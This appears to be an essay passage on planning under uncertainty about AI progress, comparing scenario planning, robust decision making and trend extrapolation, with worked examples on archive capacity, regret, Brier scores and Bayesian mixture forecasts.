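A forecaster with no new data can use data from elsewhere. The software described in *postshock* adjusts a forecast using "donor" series that have been through a similar shock. Mathematics could in principle be a donor for other fields, since AI reached it early, but it suits AI too well to be a good donor for biology.

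### What scenarios do to judgement

Planners use scenarios partly to avoid fixing on a single forecast, but imagining a future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. They then gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they had imagined, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect.

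The same thing could easily happen with AI. Someone who gives AI progress a 30% chance of slowing might, if asked about each cause separately, give 20% each to a slowdown caused mainly by a shortage of chips, by a lack of data, and by regulation, for a total of 60%. Planners can catch this mistake only if they assign probabilities and add them up.

Evidence that scenarios improve decisions is limited. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, who specialise in scenario planning, cite research in which it helped leaders develop more flexible strategies (*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, 2026). One of two less encouraging studies they describe found that many of the 24 large Australian companies it examined treated climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise. Only some could point to concrete changes in their investments or risk management.

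The other study concerns NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team wrote scenarios that included commercial and international spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The centre later adopted one of the rejected ideas, connecting NASA with outside partners. The scenarios may have prepared people for this change, but the rise of commercial spaceflight might have led the centre to make it anyway. Neither study compared similar organisations with and without scenarios, so neither can show how much difference the scenarios made. *Polyscene* (2026) reports that the wider evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision.

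A small set of scenarios can also leave out the future that matters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours scenario planning for AI policy, describes a study in which 14 uncertainties could combine in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the set is only as good as those forecasts.

Robust decision making tries to avoid this problem. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, an American research organisation, in the early 2000s. Planners use a computer to simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

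This method works without agreed probabilities, but it requires a model that can calculate the results of a plan. If the model leaves out something important that AI changes, so will every simulation, even if there are thousands. The method's success is also hard to measure, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out.

### Planning for two growth rates

Suppose an archive's submissions have a 70% chance of growing 5% a year and a 30% chance of growing 20% a year. After ten years, they will be 1.6 times today's number on the slow path and 6.2 times on the fast one. The average is

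0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 6.2 = 3.0

The multiple for submissions will not be near the average of 3.0 on either path. Averaging the growth rates first would give 9.5% a year and a multiple of 2.5, which understates the average because it doesn't account for how strongly the fast path compounds.

The archive needs the average if its costs rise in proportion to submissions and it can pay those costs as they arise. If it pays reviewers $10 for each paper, its expected bill in year ten is 3.0 times today's. A funder that supports 100 archives could count on a total bill close to 3.0 times today's if growth speeds up or doesn't at each archive independently of the others. If AI instead speeds up growth at all of them or at none, the total will be close to either 6.2 or 1.6 times today's.

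The archive needs both paths if it has to commit in advance. Suppose one unit of capacity handles today's number of submissions, each unit costs 1 to build now, and each unit missing in year ten costs 4. The archive could also build for the slow path and pay 0.5 for the right to add capacity later at 1.5 per unit. Regret in the table is the extra cost compared with the best plan for the path that occurs.

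| Plan | Cost on the slow path | Cost on the fast path | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1.6 units | 1.6 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Build 3.0 units | 3.0 | 15.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| Build 6.2 units | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Build 1.6 units with the right to expand | 2.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Without the right to expand, the archive should build for the slow path if a missing unit costs less than about 3.3 and for the fast path if it costs more, but never for the average. The flexible plan has the lowest average cost and the smallest regret, though it is not the cheapest on either path. Calculating the regret doesn't require the 70% and 30% probabilities, so people who disagree about them could still agree on this plan.

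The flexible plan works only if the archive notices the fast path in time. Suppose it checks after two years and expands if submissions have grown more than 26%, which is halfway between the paths on a log scale. It will make the wrong choice about one time in 1,000 if yearly noise is 3%, and about one time in four if the noise is 15%.

### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend this kind of planning for advanced AI. They advise planners to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than as single estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a possible attack without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for a rapid advance in AI the same way. They say plans should be flexible enough to serve new objectives, adaptable to unexpected developments and robust to shocks.

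They also want planners to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their suggested triggers include AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies for workers can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity.

Vague triggers would cause arguments just when a response was needed. By Anthropic's figures for August 2026, the company had either passed the 50% trigger or was about halfway to it, depending on whether work that Claude does under close direction counts as substantially automated. A usable trigger would specify the measure, the organisation that takes it, the threshold and the response.

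Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI advances quickly, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Having several indicators may matter more than updating them often. If a series follows a random walk, the estimated slope depends only on its first and last values, so monthly figures add little information about the growth rate beyond what yearly ones provide. Adding independent indicators does reduce the noise, as the example of nine fields showed.

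Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a policy would change that chance. A health ministry, for example, would learn more from two forecasts of drug approvals, one with the present number of reviewers and one with twice as many. The advice is sensible, but they base it on a literature review, largely drafted by language models under their direction, and not on experiments with planners.

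### The case for extrapolation

A forecaster who describes scenarios without giving them probabilities can't be scored, and so learns little about their own judgement from the result. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who gives the slow path a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If they really believe 70%, they can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen, so they do better on average by stating what they believe.

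Scenarios also depend on expert judgement, which has a poor record against simple trends. Tetlock found that political and economic experts predicted no better than crude rules, such as assuming that recent change would continue, and often did worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is similarly negative about *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies.

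Expert opinion about AI is especially unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine better than people at every task could presumably do every job. Differences in wording and the time needed for adoption can't easily explain the 69-year gap.

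Disagreement between scenarios also has drawbacks. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that companies and governments use energy scenarios to coordinate their investments, even though the projections are often inaccurate. Conflicting scenarios can then delay investment. A single trend forecast gives everyone the same number to plan around, but if that number is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake.

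These are good reasons to distrust scenarios as forecasts, but most of the comparisons come from periods when the processes behind the trends had not changed much. When AI changed mathematics, Metaculus users forecast the next Millennium Prize solution far better than the curve of past waiting times did. This shows that people can use information missing from an old series, but not that judgement is generally reliable, because other experts did badly.

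Planners can also fix the scoring problem by attaching probabilities or dated predictions to their scenarios, as *AI 2027* does. Convergence Analysis sees the methods as complementary, because scenarios help planners find the questions that most need a forecast. In the archive example, the question is whether growth will exceed 26% over the next two years, and answers to it can be scored.

### Choosing a method

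Extrapolation is the better choice when the series still measures the same thing, the same kind of work still produces it, and the forecast covers a shorter period than the record. The yearly number of protein structures solved by experiment still met these conditions in 2025. Extrapolation is also reasonable under weaker conditions if the planner can easily correct a mistake. For example, a journal that hires reviewers by the month can follow the latest trend and adjust.

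After a clear break in the trend, the planner can still extrapolate, but only over a short period and with extra weight on recent data. arXiv could use its growth since 2025 to plan next spring's staffing. Using the same growth rate to forecast 2036 would be unwise, since 50% a year for ten years would multiply submissions by 58.

Scenarios are better than extrapolation when the possible paths differ widely, the data can't show which one will occur, and the decision is hard to reverse. A university planning a laboratory that must last 20 years is in this position. It doesn't need to estimate how likely each path is if it can find an affordable design that works tolerably on all of them. If every affordable design fails badly on at least one path, the university has to judge which paths are more likely.

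That calls for a mixture of the two methods. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) describes one in which each scenario modifies a statistical forecast and the planner combines the results:

f(y) = w₀f₀(y) + w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + …

Here f₀ is the probability distribution from the statistical forecast, f₁ and f₂ are the same distribution modified by each scenario, and the weights w add up to 1. The planner can use the average of f to estimate costs that rise in proportion to the quantity being forecast, and still see the separate paths when choosing how much to build.

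New data can then change the weights. Suppose the planner starts with 70% on the slow path and 30% on the fast one, the yearly noise is 5%, and submissions grow 15% in the first year. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast path rises to 61%, and the average multiple for the following ten years rises from 3.0 to 4.4. A forecaster who added the same year to a twenty-year average of 5% growth would raise the estimate to only about 5.5%. The mixture forecast changes more because the planner had already described a faster path. If the true path is unlike either scenario, the weights will still shift towards whichever fits the data better, so the planner should keep some weight on a much wider forecast.

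No method helps if the planner forecasts the wrong measure. After a measurement break, the number of papers may still be the right measure for an archive planning how many servers and moderators it needs, but not for a funder that wants to know how much science its money will buy.
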